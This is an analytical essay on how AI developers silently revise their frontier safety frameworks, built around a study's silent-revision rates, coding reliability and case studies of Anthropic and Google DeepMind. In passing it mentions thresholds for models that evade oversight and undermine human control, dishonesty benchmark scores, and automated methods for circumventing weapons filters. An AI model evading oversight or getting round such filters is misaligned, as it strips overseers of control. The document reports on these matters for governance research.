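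A worse problem than the unnecessary alerts was that the service was monitoring an outdated page. The address that ConductAtlas (2026) gives for the framework is Meta's announcement post from February 2025. By the time monitoring began on 6 July 2026, Meta had already replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a separate file at a different address. If Meta had rewritten its thresholds that summer, the service would have missed the change and continued to report headlines.

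Comparing versions of the right document can still turn up many trivial changes. On 14 July, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) reported that Anthropic had modified 251 sentences of the system card. Many of the differences were in spacing, punctuation and page numbering. Anthropic had also added a changelog for an update made on 10 July. Someone checking whether a test result had changed would have to read all 251 sentences or trust the changelog.

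In its record for the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, ConductAtlas notes that it computed the hash from extracted text and did not record the version of the extraction software. A different version might break lines or join words differently, which would change the hash even if Anthropic had not changed the file. Hashing the original PDF, as Zhu does, avoids this problem. It also avoids alerts about news links if the tracker follows the PDF and not the page around it.

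### What saved copies cannot recover

If a developer posts a file and replaces it before the next capture, the archive will have no copy of the first text. Even with good coverage, outsiders can often tell only that a change happened between two dates. Capturing a page twice a day narrows that window to about twelve hours, but capturing it once a month leaves a window of about a month. The timing can matter a great deal when a company revises a rule shortly before releasing a model, as Anthropic did eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4.

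Naver's 2024 framework exists in English only as a summary page, so a provision in the full 2026 document can look like a new commitment when the summary had just left it out. Zhu warns that comparing the two overstates how much Naver added.

A developer can also change what a commitment means in practice without changing its text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Whichever reading was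 right, the framework's text was the same before and after the dispute, so a tracker that compares versions would have found no change.

xAI did something similar with its 50 percent limit on dishonesty. A week after publishing the limit in August 2025, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent on the MASK benchmark. The company's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. An outsider could discover that exception only by comparing the framework with the model's published test results.

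## Measuring how much change goes unannounced

Individual cases show that silent revisions happen, but not how common they are. Measuring that requires counting every material change in a revision, including those the developer fully announced. Zhu did this for eight revisions that came with a changelog or an announcement. Developers had fully announced 36 percent of the material changes, partly announced 34 percent, and left out 30 percent.

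### What Zhu counted

Zhu traced the commitments through twelve of the nineteen revisions. Four of the twelve are xAI's and have no revision accounts, so a silent revision rate can be calculated only for the other eight.

Zhu left seven revisions out of this tracing. Five came with a redline, and Zhu scored these as having no silent changes. The developers explained the other two, Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0, without a redline. The results therefore cover eight of the ten revisions explained that way.

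Zhu's 710 entries cover both the old commitments and the newly added ones, and fall into nine categories. Six concern how a developer determines whether a model is dangerous and what it does in response. The other three are governance, security and mitigation.

Zhu considered and rejected simpler tests than the six-part definition of a material change. Counting every edit would give a rewording the same weight as a new rule. Looking only at verbs such as "will" and "may" would miss most of the material changes, which altered scope, responsibility or consequences.

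One of Zhu's rules fits capability thresholds badly. Under the codebook, the written instructions for classifying entries, a sentence is a commitment only if its grammatical subject is the developer or someone in a named role, and sentences that define terms don't count. Capability thresholds are mostly definitions. DeepMind's threshold for AI research, for example, describes what someone has used a model to do and never mentions the company. Zhu sensibly included it anyway, but a coder who applied the rule literally would leave it out and find fewer changed thresholds.

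### The strict rate and the lenient rate

Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision and coded the change as announced, partly announced or silent. If the account mentions only a group of commitments, the change is silent unless the group is specific enough for a reader to find those commitments in the framework.

These codes give two versions of the silent revision rate, depending on how one treats the partly announced changes:

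- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate of unannounced change, which includes the partly announced changes, is therefore 24 out of 42, or 57 percent. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10 out of 42, or 24 percent.

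Even the strict rate is somewhat lenient toward developers. If an account describes a whole group of commitments as looser, Zhu counts every loosened commitment in the group as announced. Anthropic's post about version 3.0 said the company was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first classified the dropped promise to delete model weights as partly announced on this basis, and later as announced. Someone who read the post would know that Anthropic had relaxed its promises, but not that it had dropped this one.

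Zhu reports each rate with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with a method called the Wilson score interval, which works reasonably well for small numbers. For *k* unannounced changes out of *n*, it is:

- Midpoint = (*k* + 1.92) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)
- Margin on either side = 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

With 24 changes out of 42, OpenAI's strict rate has an interval of 42 to 71 percent (a midpoint of 56.5 percent, plus or minus 14.3 points). The interval describes OpenAI's underlying habit rather than sampling error, because Zhu looked at every commitment in the revision. If OpenAI had a fixed chance of failing to announce any given change, any value in that range would fit what it did in this revision reasonably well.

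The formula treats the changes as independent, but they aren't, because one sentence in a changelog can cover several changes and a careless writer is likely to be careless throughout. This matters more when Zhu pools all eight revisions and gets an interval of 59 to 69 percent. If each revision instead counts as a single observation, the average strict rate is 66 percent, and the spread between revisions gives an interval of roughly 56 to 76 percent. This second estimate is a better guide to the next revision, though eight observations are very few.

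### Results by developer and by subject

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
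| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to second version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Microsoft has the highest rate on both readings. Because it has only 21 changes, its strict rate has a wide interval, 65 to 95 percent, which overlaps with OpenAI's, so the order of the developers is less certain than it looks in the table. The two DeepMind revisions differ from each other more than most of the companies do. The combined strict rate is 62 percent for Anthropic's two revisions and 63 percent for DeepMind's.

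Leaving xAI out of the table is logical, but it means the least open company is not ranked. Zhu found 88 material changes in xAI's four revisions. Counting all of them as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

The triggers and thresholds category covers the results that count as crossing a threshold and the rules on when tests must take place. Sixty of the changes in this category came with a revision account. Developers announced 24 of these, partly announced 25 and left out 11. The strict rate is therefore 60 percent, and the lenient rate is 18 percent, the lowest of any category. Developers usually mention that their thresholds or testing triggers have changed, but in most cases a reader can't tell from the account how.

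Governance has the highest strict rate, at 78 percent, and the scope of testing has the lowest, at 46 percent. Several categories are small, and Zhu draws no conclusions from the differences between them. The category for outside involvement in testing, for example, contains just 17 changes with an account.

All these rates give every change equal weight, so a developer could have a low rate even if it left its most important change unannounced. In its account of version 2.0, Anthropic did not mention that its general promise to pause had become a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu counts this as one silent change, the same as a silent change to a minor reporting duty.

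### Which way the changes went

Zhu also recorded whether each change bound the developer more or less. Across all twelve traced revisions, including xAI's, 306 existing commitments changed materially. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75 percent. Relocated commitments moved to a companion document or a section of nonbinding recommendations. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one developer is left out. Under Zhu's rules, the 54 changes that bound the developer more in some ways and less in others count as weakenings. Excluding them lowers the share to 70 percent.

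Weakenings were a minority of the changes to existing commitments in some revisions. They made up 38 percent in DeepMind's version 3.1, 46 percent in Meta's version 2, and one of four in xAI's December 2025 revision.

The 75 percent figure includes the commitments that developers removed but not the 173 they added, so it is not the share of all changes that loosened a framework. If each addition is counted as a strengthening, about 250 changes bound developers more and 230 bound them less, so weakenings are 48 percent of the total.

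The 75 percent figure shows that when a developer rewrote an existing commitment, the new version was usually weaker. Neither percentage measures whether the frameworks became stronger or weaker overall, since a new promise to "consider" something counts as much as a lost promise to pause. The additions are also unevenly distributed. Meta made 57 of them in a single revision, and Naver's count is too high because its old framework is available in English only as a summary.

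Zhu then compared how openly developers announced different kinds of change. On the strict reading, they failed to fully announce 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent). The share was 62 percent for additions and 74 percent for outright removals, slightly higher than for weakenings in general.

This gap nearly vanishes on the lenient reading, where developers left 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings out of their accounts. The difference is in the partly announced changes, which make up 37 percent of weakenings but only 22 percent of strengthenings. Developers were more likely to leave out the direction of a change when they mentioned a weakening than when they mentioned a strengthening.

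Part of the gap follows from how Zhu classifies general statements. Suppose a developer writes that it has strengthened its security measures, and the new version makes two of them stricter and one looser. The stricter measures count as announced, because the statement gives their direction correctly, while the looser one counts as only partly announced. That is fair, since the statement would mislead a reader about the looser measure. But a single positive sentence can then produce the gap even if nobody decided to treat weakenings differently.

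The gap also depends heavily on DeepMind, which fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions but 11 of the 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, the strict rates are 65 percent for weakenings and 59 percent for strengthenings, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 6.

Zhu reports that weakenings were less likely to be announced than strengthenings in every one of the eight revisions except Anthropic's version 2.0. But four of those seven revisions had four or fewer strengthenings. OpenAI, for example, made two and announced one. In each of these four revisions, the result would reverse if one fewer strengthening had been announced.

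If direction made no difference, a gap as large as the pooled one would be unlikely (*p* = 0.022 on a standard statistical test). But this test, like the confidence intervals, treats the changes as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The data give some reason to suspect that developers describe their weakenings less clearly, though they are too limited to establish this as an industry-wide habit.

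### Whether a better account leaves less out

It is unclear whether a changelog with separate entries covers more of a revision than a blog post does. The strict rate was 61 percent for the five revisions with itemized accounts and 70 percent for the three with narrative ones, but with so few revisions the difference could easily be chance. Zhu calculated the difference for all 56 ways of labeling three of the eight revisions as narrative, and about one in eight gave a gap at least as large as the real one. On the lenient reading, the two kinds of account are only three points apart.

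Zhu finds the number of separate items a developer lists more promising. The strict rate tended to be lower in revisions with more items, with a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would mean that more items always went with a lower rate. The length of the account in words was more weakly correlated with the rate, at −0.24. With eight revisions, the correlation of −0.58 could also be due to chance.

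Zhu's example of this is weaker than it seems. Microsoft listed six items for 21 changes and had a strict rate of 86 percent, while OpenAI listed twelve for 42 and had a strict rate of 57 percent. Both companies listed one item for every three and a half changes, so OpenAI's lower rate can't come from itemizing its revision more finely. Across all eight revisions, the correlation between the strict rate and the number of items per change is only −0.13. The specificity of the items seems to matter instead, and counting them doesn't measure that.

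A redline should be the only form of account that shows every change, and Zhu tested this by tracing all of Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of the 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marks all five changes. Zhu then checked the changes against only the two written accounts that Anthropic published with the redline, the changelog in the policy and the entry on its website. Without the redline, two of the five changes were unannounced on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

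Anthropic silently changed when a Risk Report must cover a model used only inside the company. The other change concerned how Anthropic uses internal feedback on those reports. The changelog mentions that subject but not what changed.

Zhu scores the redlined revision at zero but acknowledges that this is partly a matter of definition. For every other kind of account, a change counts as announced only if a reader would learn its direction. Anthropic never stated the direction of these two changes, so under the same rule both would be partly announced, giving a strict rate of 40 percent and a lenient rate of zero. Even so, a redline guarantees that a careful reader can find every change, which no changelog in the study does.

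### How much depends on the coding

The rates depend on what counts as one commitment. For example, Zhu records Naver's old goal of quarterly evaluations and its rule on sixfold performance increases as a single entry, and counts the change to that entry as announced. If they were two entries, the loss of the quarterly goal would count as silent. Splitting commitments more finely tends to raise the rate of silent changes when a developer describes its changes in broad terms.

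Zhu tested this by counting sections of the frameworks instead of commitments. The eight revisions changed 170 sections, of which 49 percent were silent under the strict definition and 20 percent under the lenient one. This count is generous because a section with one announced change and five silent ones counts as announced. If a section instead counts as silent when more than half of its changes are silent, the strict rate is 58 percent. The strict rate could therefore reasonably be anywhere from about half to about two-thirds.

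The rates also depend on who classifies the entries. The Claude model that did the initial matching also made the first classification, using a codebook that had no category yet for partly announced changes. Zhu added the category a day later and reviewed 244 entries individually. Of the other 466, Zhu checked 45, changed one, and accepted the rest. Zhu then had the same model classify everything three more times from scratch. For 249 entries, at least one of these runs differed from Zhu's classification, often because the model classified a change as partly announced and Zhu had classified it as unannounced. Zhu went through all 249 again, had fresh copies of the model classify them without access to the earlier answers, and made further corrections.

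These corrections lowered the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent, but they lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. Most of them moved changes from silent to partly announced, which lowers the lenient rate and by definition doesn't affect the strict rate. For the same reason, Zhu's remark that the first round of corrections ran against the strict finding doesn't hold up. Of the 56 announcement codes that changed in that round, 46 went from silent to partly announced, which left the strict rate unchanged, and another eight went from announced to partly announced, which raised it.

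As a last check, two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers usually consider values below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions.

| What the coders had to decide | First model's agreement with Zhu | Second model's agreement with Zhu | The models' agreement with each other |
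|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a change is material | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Whether the commitment became weaker, stronger, and so on | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Whether the change is announced, partly announced or silent | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The coders agree closely on what changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the developer announced the change, which is what the silent revision rate is meant to measure. The two models also agree more with each other than with Zhu, so they seem to apply the rules in a similar way that differs somewhat from Zhu's.

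The models and Zhu disagreed mostly about whether changes were announced or partly announced, so each model still agreed with Zhu 94 percent of the time on whether a change was silent. The current lenient rate may therefore be easier for others to reproduce than the strict one, even though it changed more during the study. The evidence for a gap between weakenings and strengthenings is weaker, because the gap appears only if partly announced changes count as unannounced. The disagreement had a modest effect on the strict rate, which was 52 and 55 percent under the two models' classifications of the sample, compared with 58 percent under Zhu's.

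Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. Zhu also wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the outcome, and settled the disputed entries. The second opinions all came from Claude models, which may share the same mistakes, so their agreement shows that they apply the rules consistently but not necessarily correctly.

Using Claude also creates a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes it and Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. The lenient rate is 24 percent for Anthropic and 35 percent for the other developers combined. Bias toward Anthropic could explain this difference, but so could Anthropic's unusually long accounts. The strict rates are closer, at 62 and 66 percent. Zhu has published the fifty-entry sample with instructions, so a few volunteers or another company's model could test for bias without much work. As of early December 2026,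 nobody appears to have published such a test, any other replication of the study, or a reply to it.

It is also unclear whether 64 percent is unusual, because Zhu knows of no comparable figure for other industries. The closest precedent the study cites, an analysis of more than a million privacy policies saved by the Internet Archive, did not compare the changes with what the companies said about them. Banks and airlines may announce changes to their terms just as incompletely. A high rate would still be a problem for anyone who relies on AI developers' accounts of their changes, but without a comparison it can't show that these developers are worse than other companies.

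### Scoring frameworks at one moment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, scores the frameworks' contents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of a score from 0 to 100 percent. A promise that the developer "may" do something earns less than a promise that it "will".

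Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Cohere was last with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so low scores are partly a result of companies not doing things that other AI developers already do. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

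A score of this kind does not measure a developer's silent revision rate. Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18 percent, but Microsoft has the highest silent revision rate of any developer, while Amazon has never revised its framework. A developer can also have a weak framework and announce every change to it.

Scores can also fail to reflect a moved threshold. SaferAI's criteria give a developer credit for defining its thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer could do well on this while setting them too high to catch dangerous models in time. If a company raised a threshold but defined it just as clearly, its score could stay the same, while Zhu's method would record a weakening. Scores also go out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced two months after the study came out.

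SaferAI's researchers listed only the changes between versions that had lowered a developer's score. They described two in xAI's August 2025 revision and five in DeepMind's version 3.0, one of which replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". Zhu counted 34 material changes in the same xAI revision and 32 in the DeepMind one.

The lists are shorter partly because the researchers grouped related edits and partly because they were looking for lost points. Half of the changes Zhu found in xAI's revision, and nearly half of those in DeepMind's, strengthened the policy or added to it, so the lists alone give too bleak a picture of both. Where the two studies agree, they don't fully confirm each other, because Zhu used several of SaferAI's examples to calibrate the codebook.

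The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relies on expert opinion instead. Seven reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, 35 of them kept from the previous edition so that readers could follow each company over time. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. This supports Zhu's finding about the direction of change for one important type of promise, but the reviewers did not count changes or check whether the companies had announced them.

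Meta nevertheless rose from sixth place to fourth, and the Future of Life Institute credited its framework with describing risks and threats in more detail. Zhu's figures for Meta's version 2 fit this, with 57 new commitments and only 11 weakened ones. Meta failed to fully announce 54 of its 81 changes, but 42 of those 54 were new commitments, which account for most of its high silent revision rate.

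## Telling a justified update from a moved goalpost

Counting the changes in a framework can show that it became weaker, but not whether the developer was right to weaken it. A company may drop a promise because it has learned that the promise was a mistake, or because the promise has become hard to keep. Both reasons can apply to the same revision, which is partly why people who had read the same documents disagreed sharply about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

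### The case for changing the rules

Developers based their early thresholds on guesses about models that did not exist yet, and some of the thresholds turned out to be very hard to test. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it could run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but evidence that it considered inconclusive itself was unlikely to persuade governments or other companies.

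Anthropic gave two other reasons for the revision. Politics had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that much more capable models would need. It cited RAND, which calls the top level of its security scale, SL5, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promises by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

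Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that hard thresholds also distort the judgment of the people who apply them. If a company must stop once it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

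Later events fit this account. In November 2026, nine months after giving up its general promise to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research. But a critic could reply that the declaration was easy to make because it had so few consequences. The pressure Karnofsky describes is also a reason to keep the consequence and instead let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

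In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give the revision qualified support. Both work at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, and both disliked the update at first. They concluded that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use its escape clause for careless competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option because they would rather have a company admit its constraints than leave commitments in place that it won't follow.

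They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. The revision changed the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

### The case against

If a developer drops each safety commitment as soon as it becomes expensive, the commitments never change what the developer does. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, notes that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

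Gallagher partly agrees with Anthropic about what went wrong, writing that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Anthropic concluded that it should promise less, but Gallagher concluded that companies should not write their own standards.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more concerned about the people who had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023, when a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted them from the policy and replied that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text was clear, not that Anthropic would never change it. Anthropic had always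 reserved the right to revise the policy, but a reader of the 2023 exchange would reasonably have expected a pause if the conditions were met.

Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change in advance, which he considered much better than quietly altering the policy just before a release. They objected that a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Most of what Williams and Freund say is compatible with this, since they also note that some people lost trust in Anthropic and were not wrong to be skeptical.

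Williams and Freund worried more about what other companies would do. Many had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now loosen their own commitments, especially on pausing, without adopting the transparency measures introduced in version 3.0. Meta dropped its "Do not release" rule six weeks later. The timing is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it, and Meta may have drafted the change earlier.

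### What evidence would separate the two

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives. They can, however, look at the circumstances of a revision:

| Evidence | Suggests a justified update | Suggests a moved goalpost |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No imminent release depends on the new wording | The change comes just before a release that the old wording could have delayed |
| Direction | Commitments become stronger as well as weaker | Nearly all the changes bind the developer less |
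| New evidence | The developer learned something after writing the old rule, and shows what it was | The reasons were already known when the developer wrote the old rule |
| Distance from the old line | No model is close to it | A model has reached it or soon will |
| Substitute | Another safeguard covers the same danger | Nothing replaces the old commitment |

No single row is decisive, and the evidence is more convincing when several agree. Developers often discover that a threshold is badly designed when a model gets close to it, because that is when they first have to apply it, so a revision made at that point can still be honest. A substitute can also be much weaker than what it replaces.

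### Anthropic's version 3.0

The timing mostly favors Anthropic. Version 3.0 came two weeks after the company announced its finding on Claude Opus 4.6, whereas in 2025 it narrowed its security standard eight days before a release. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was not a last-minute response to one model.

The direction of Anthropic's changes is evidence of moved goalposts. By Zhu's count, 56 of the 60 existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere, although the company also added 26 new ones.

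Anthropic was also getting close to the old thresholds. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and according to Karnofsky its leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing or slowing down drastically. So Anthropic changed the rule because it expected the rule to constrain it. It said so openly, which makes the revision honest, but it is still what critics mean by moving a goalpost.

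Some of the evidence behind the change was new. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biology results would be, and it had since learned from experience that the ASL-3 safeguards were feasible. Its evidence about security is less persuasive. RAND called SL5 impossible in a 2024 assessment, published before Anthropic wrote version 2.0 of its policy. In addition, the next security standard due under the old policy was ASL-4, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's SL4, one level below SL5.

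Anthropic did provide substitutes. Besides the Risk Reports, it now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. It promises to grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them, launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Meeting these two goals is weak evidence of whether the Roadmap can make the company do something difficult.

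A third, harder goal was to develop an internal method for getting around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system that met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is real progress on a stated target, though Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

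The Risk Reports have given outsiders more material for criticism than they would have had under the old policy. In October 2026, METR published a review of the section of an Anthropic report on the danger that the company's models pursue unintended goals. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". But METR's criticism does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, whereas the old policy could have.

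Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argued that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. Anthropic later drafted a bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

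Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down alone, at least briefly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He described the delay as voluntary. Mowshowitz had promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. Six weeks is probably too short to count. But if Anthropic can delay for that long, it could have used version 3.0 to promise a short, limited delay, rather than tying its remaining promises so closely to what competitors do.

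Anthropic had good reasons to abandon an open-ended promise to pause, and it disclosed them, but they do not explain everything else it removed. For example, the difficulty of acting alone does not explain why it stopped keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, since keeping the list required no one else's cooperation.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision looks very different. Zhu found that it strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. It also added eleven new ones.

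The main addition in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a lower kind of threshold, called "Tracked Capability Levels", for models that could cause significant harm, short of the severe harm that its existing thresholds cover. One level is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, had treated its thresholds for undermining human control as illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Google now has to assess the remaining risk periodically once a model reaches the new level.

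Google also raised the security it recommends for models that cross its misuse thresholds, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments. A smaller edit tightened the rules for accepting risk. Under version 3.0, Google would consider a model over a misuse threshold acceptable "if, for example," it met certain conditions. Version 3.1 drops "for example", which makes the conditions requirements.

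*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the revision a meaningful improvement but criticizes its new thresholds as vague. The lower weapons threshold differs from the higher one mainly in covering "significant" instead of "severe" harm, and Google does not explain the difference. The stronger security level remains a recommendation, and Google can decide that a different level is adequate.

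One of the less visible changes is much harder to justify on the same evidence. Version 3.0 committed Google to a further risk assessment whenever a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Under version 3.1, that is no longer enough to require a full assessment. Google must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

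Google had been in a dispute over the old rule two months earlier. On 12 February it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Gallagher reports that when The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the release, Google published a separate model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

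Google's first answer would be easier to defend under the April text, both because of the second condition and because the new glossary counts versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. The change weakens the retesting rule, came soon after a model had arguably triggered the old rule, and was made without Google publishing new evidence for it. Google did describe a screening step for deciding whether a full assessment is necessary, but it says only that it "may" test for dangerous abilities in that step.

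With this change, Google may only have been writing down how it already understood the rule, since version 3.0 had given the second condition as the reason for reassessing models. Repeating every test for a model that has only become better at translation would also waste effort. But readers who relied on Google's account of the update could not have weighed these reasons, because it left out the change. In the changelog, Google mentioned only "more detail on our risk management process". In the two sentences it added to an old announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), it mentioned only the new thresholds and the extra detail.

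A revision that mostly strengthens a framework can still contain a change that looks like a moved goalpost, and the reverse is also possible. Judging each important change separately is therefore more reliable than judging a whole version.

### Why changes go unmentioned without bad faith

Omissions like this one invite suspicion, but Zhu describes two ways they can arise without anyone intending to deceive. The first is structural secrecy, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a large organization, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how the small departures from the rules add up. For safety frameworks, this means that the people who write the changelog record the changes they set out to make. If they rewrite a whole section for clarity and weaken a commitment in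 the process, they may never notice.

The other is decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in the 1970s. Organizations maintain a formal structure to satisfy outsiders but do their actual work differently. Such an organization will tend to advertise new safeguards and say less about those it loosens, even if nobody has decided to hide anything.

If structural secrecy is the cause, changes should be missing from the changelog regardless of whether they are flattering, whereas decoupling should result in more omissions of unflattering changes. Zhu thinks the many vague entries fit structural secrecy, while the higher rate of unannounced weakenings fits decoupling.

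The evidence for decoupling is weak, since the gap between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears when partly announced changes count as announced. The two revisions examined here also support different explanations. Google fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings in version 3.1 and none of its six weakenings, as decoupling predicts. In version 3.0, Anthropic did not fully announce about three-quarters of each kind of change, which fits structural secrecy better. New commitments also count against decoupling, because companies should be especially eager to advertise them, yet they did not fully announce 62 percent.

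Companies have also announced some of their most embarrassing changes, including Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause and Meta's removal of "Do not release". This suggests that whether a company announces a change may depend more on how deliberate the change was than on how it looks. But these changes were too prominent to hide by leaving them out of a changelog, so they don't rule out decoupling for smaller ones. If companies announce new safeguards more often than weakenings, structural secrecy could also explain the gap, because a new safeguard usually has a team that built it and wants to mention it, whereas a weakening may be a side effect of editing. Developers don't publish the drafts and internal comments that would show whether the people who wrote a changelog knew about the changes they left out.

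### Whether exposing broken promises discourages new ones

Some people who follow these policies worry that publicizing every broken commitment will discourage companies from making specific ones. A company that makes ten precise promises and breaks two may well be safer than one that promises nothing, but only the first can appear on a list of broken promises. Vague promises are also less risky for a company, because outsiders can rarely prove that it failed to act "as appropriate".

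xAI's 50 percent limit on dishonesty shows how this could happen. Critics noticed when a coding model exceeded it, and Gallagher also drew attention to a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, because it came in just under the limit at 49 percent. xAI has since dropped the limit. The criticism may have had nothing to do with that, but a company in its position would have learned that a vaguer criterion attracts less trouble.

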